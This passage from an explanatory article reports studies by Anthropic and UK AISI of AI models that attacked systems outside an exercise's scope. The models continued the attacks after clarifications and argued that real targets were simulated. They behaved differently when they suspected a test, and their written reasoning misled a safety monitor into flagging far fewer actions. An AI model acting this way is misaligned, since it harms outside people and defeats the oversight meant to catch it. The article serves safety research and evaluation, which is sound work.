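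With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. The clarifications alone did not stop the attack, which differs a little from Anthropic's result, where one unambiguous statement of fact was enough to block the original plan. The reason may be that Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model saw, while UK AISI's clarifications were in a long summary. Anthropic found a similar effect with reminders of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

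Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 types of argument that the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, none of which supports that conclusion. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. In 12% it cited the date as 2026, which was correct. All 15 types favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model carry on.

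One of these arguments undermines the expected-value rule. The argument is that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. On this reasoning, the worse an action would be if the target were real, the surer the model becomes that it is not. So p falls as L rises, and pL may never become large enough for the rule to forbid the action.

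### How often models do the same in simulations

Seven or nine runs are too few to show how common the behaviour is, so both organisations built simulated versions. Anthropic used exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic advises caution about these rates because the program that ran the simulation actively pushed the models towards misconduct. Also, the models took severely harmful actions only when they had stated that the systems or the people in them were fake, which was true in these simulations.

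Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The newer Claude models look much safer here than in Anthropic's test, probably in part because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity. Kumari reports in the news article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the UK incident from one point in its transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of cases and three other models in 0% to 13%.

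The newer models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the exercise was a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the newer models behaved better because they are better aligned or because they are better at recognising tests. A model is more likely to attack if it thinks its victims are fake, but less likely to if it thinks somebody is testing its conduct. In either case, its behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it thought the situation was real.

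Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built most of the models, or from UK AISI, which ran one of the tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

### Three readings and what each would require

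If the models simply misunderstood their environment, the remedy is to correct the misunderstanding or make it harmless. Anthropic now asks testers to seal the environment, check that each exercise has a solution, and state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). The models took the false claim as evidence that whatever they reached was fake. An instruction applies equally in real and simulated environments, so a model can follow it without estimating how likely it is to be in either one. Letting a model give up also helps. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was down.

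This reading fits the early Opus 4.6 version and part of the research model's conduct. It does not fit Opus 4.7, which identified the company as real, and it doesn't explain Mythos 5 well, because separate copies of that model could interpret the same evidence correctly.

If the models weighed evidence badly, better information would not be enough, because they would explain it away, so their training would have to change. Anthropic reports that exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible reduced biased reasoning. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of the exercises out of Mythos 5's training, partly because employees found the resulting model more usable, and now considers this a mistake. It found no single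 cause for the bias.

A model's biased reasoning can also mislead its supervisor. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A supervisor checking whether a network is real should therefore judge the evidence without reading the agent's opinion of it.

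The third reading is that the models cared too little about harm, so they would have acted even with a correct p. The best evidence for it is that Mythos 5 went ahead about equally often whether or not it said the target might be real, and that Opus 4.7 gave a one in four chance that its target was an outsider and carried on. Both models stopped when somebody plainly told them to, which counts partly against this reading, but they did not hold back on their own when the prompt contained no prohibition.

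The last two readings are hard to separate for Mythos 5, since a model that adjusts its beliefs to suit its task will behave much like one that gives harm no weight. The remedies also overlap. Designers can train models to stop when real harm is possible, however unlikely they judge it, but a model that decides for itself which environments are possible can still convince itself that the rule doesn't apply. Limits outside the model do not have this weakness. Anthropic tested a filter that it already uses to block dangerous actions by its coding agents. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, whose conduct looked like an ordinary exercise. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this year's incidents at several organisations had different causes, but that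 in every case nobody was monitoring the tests.
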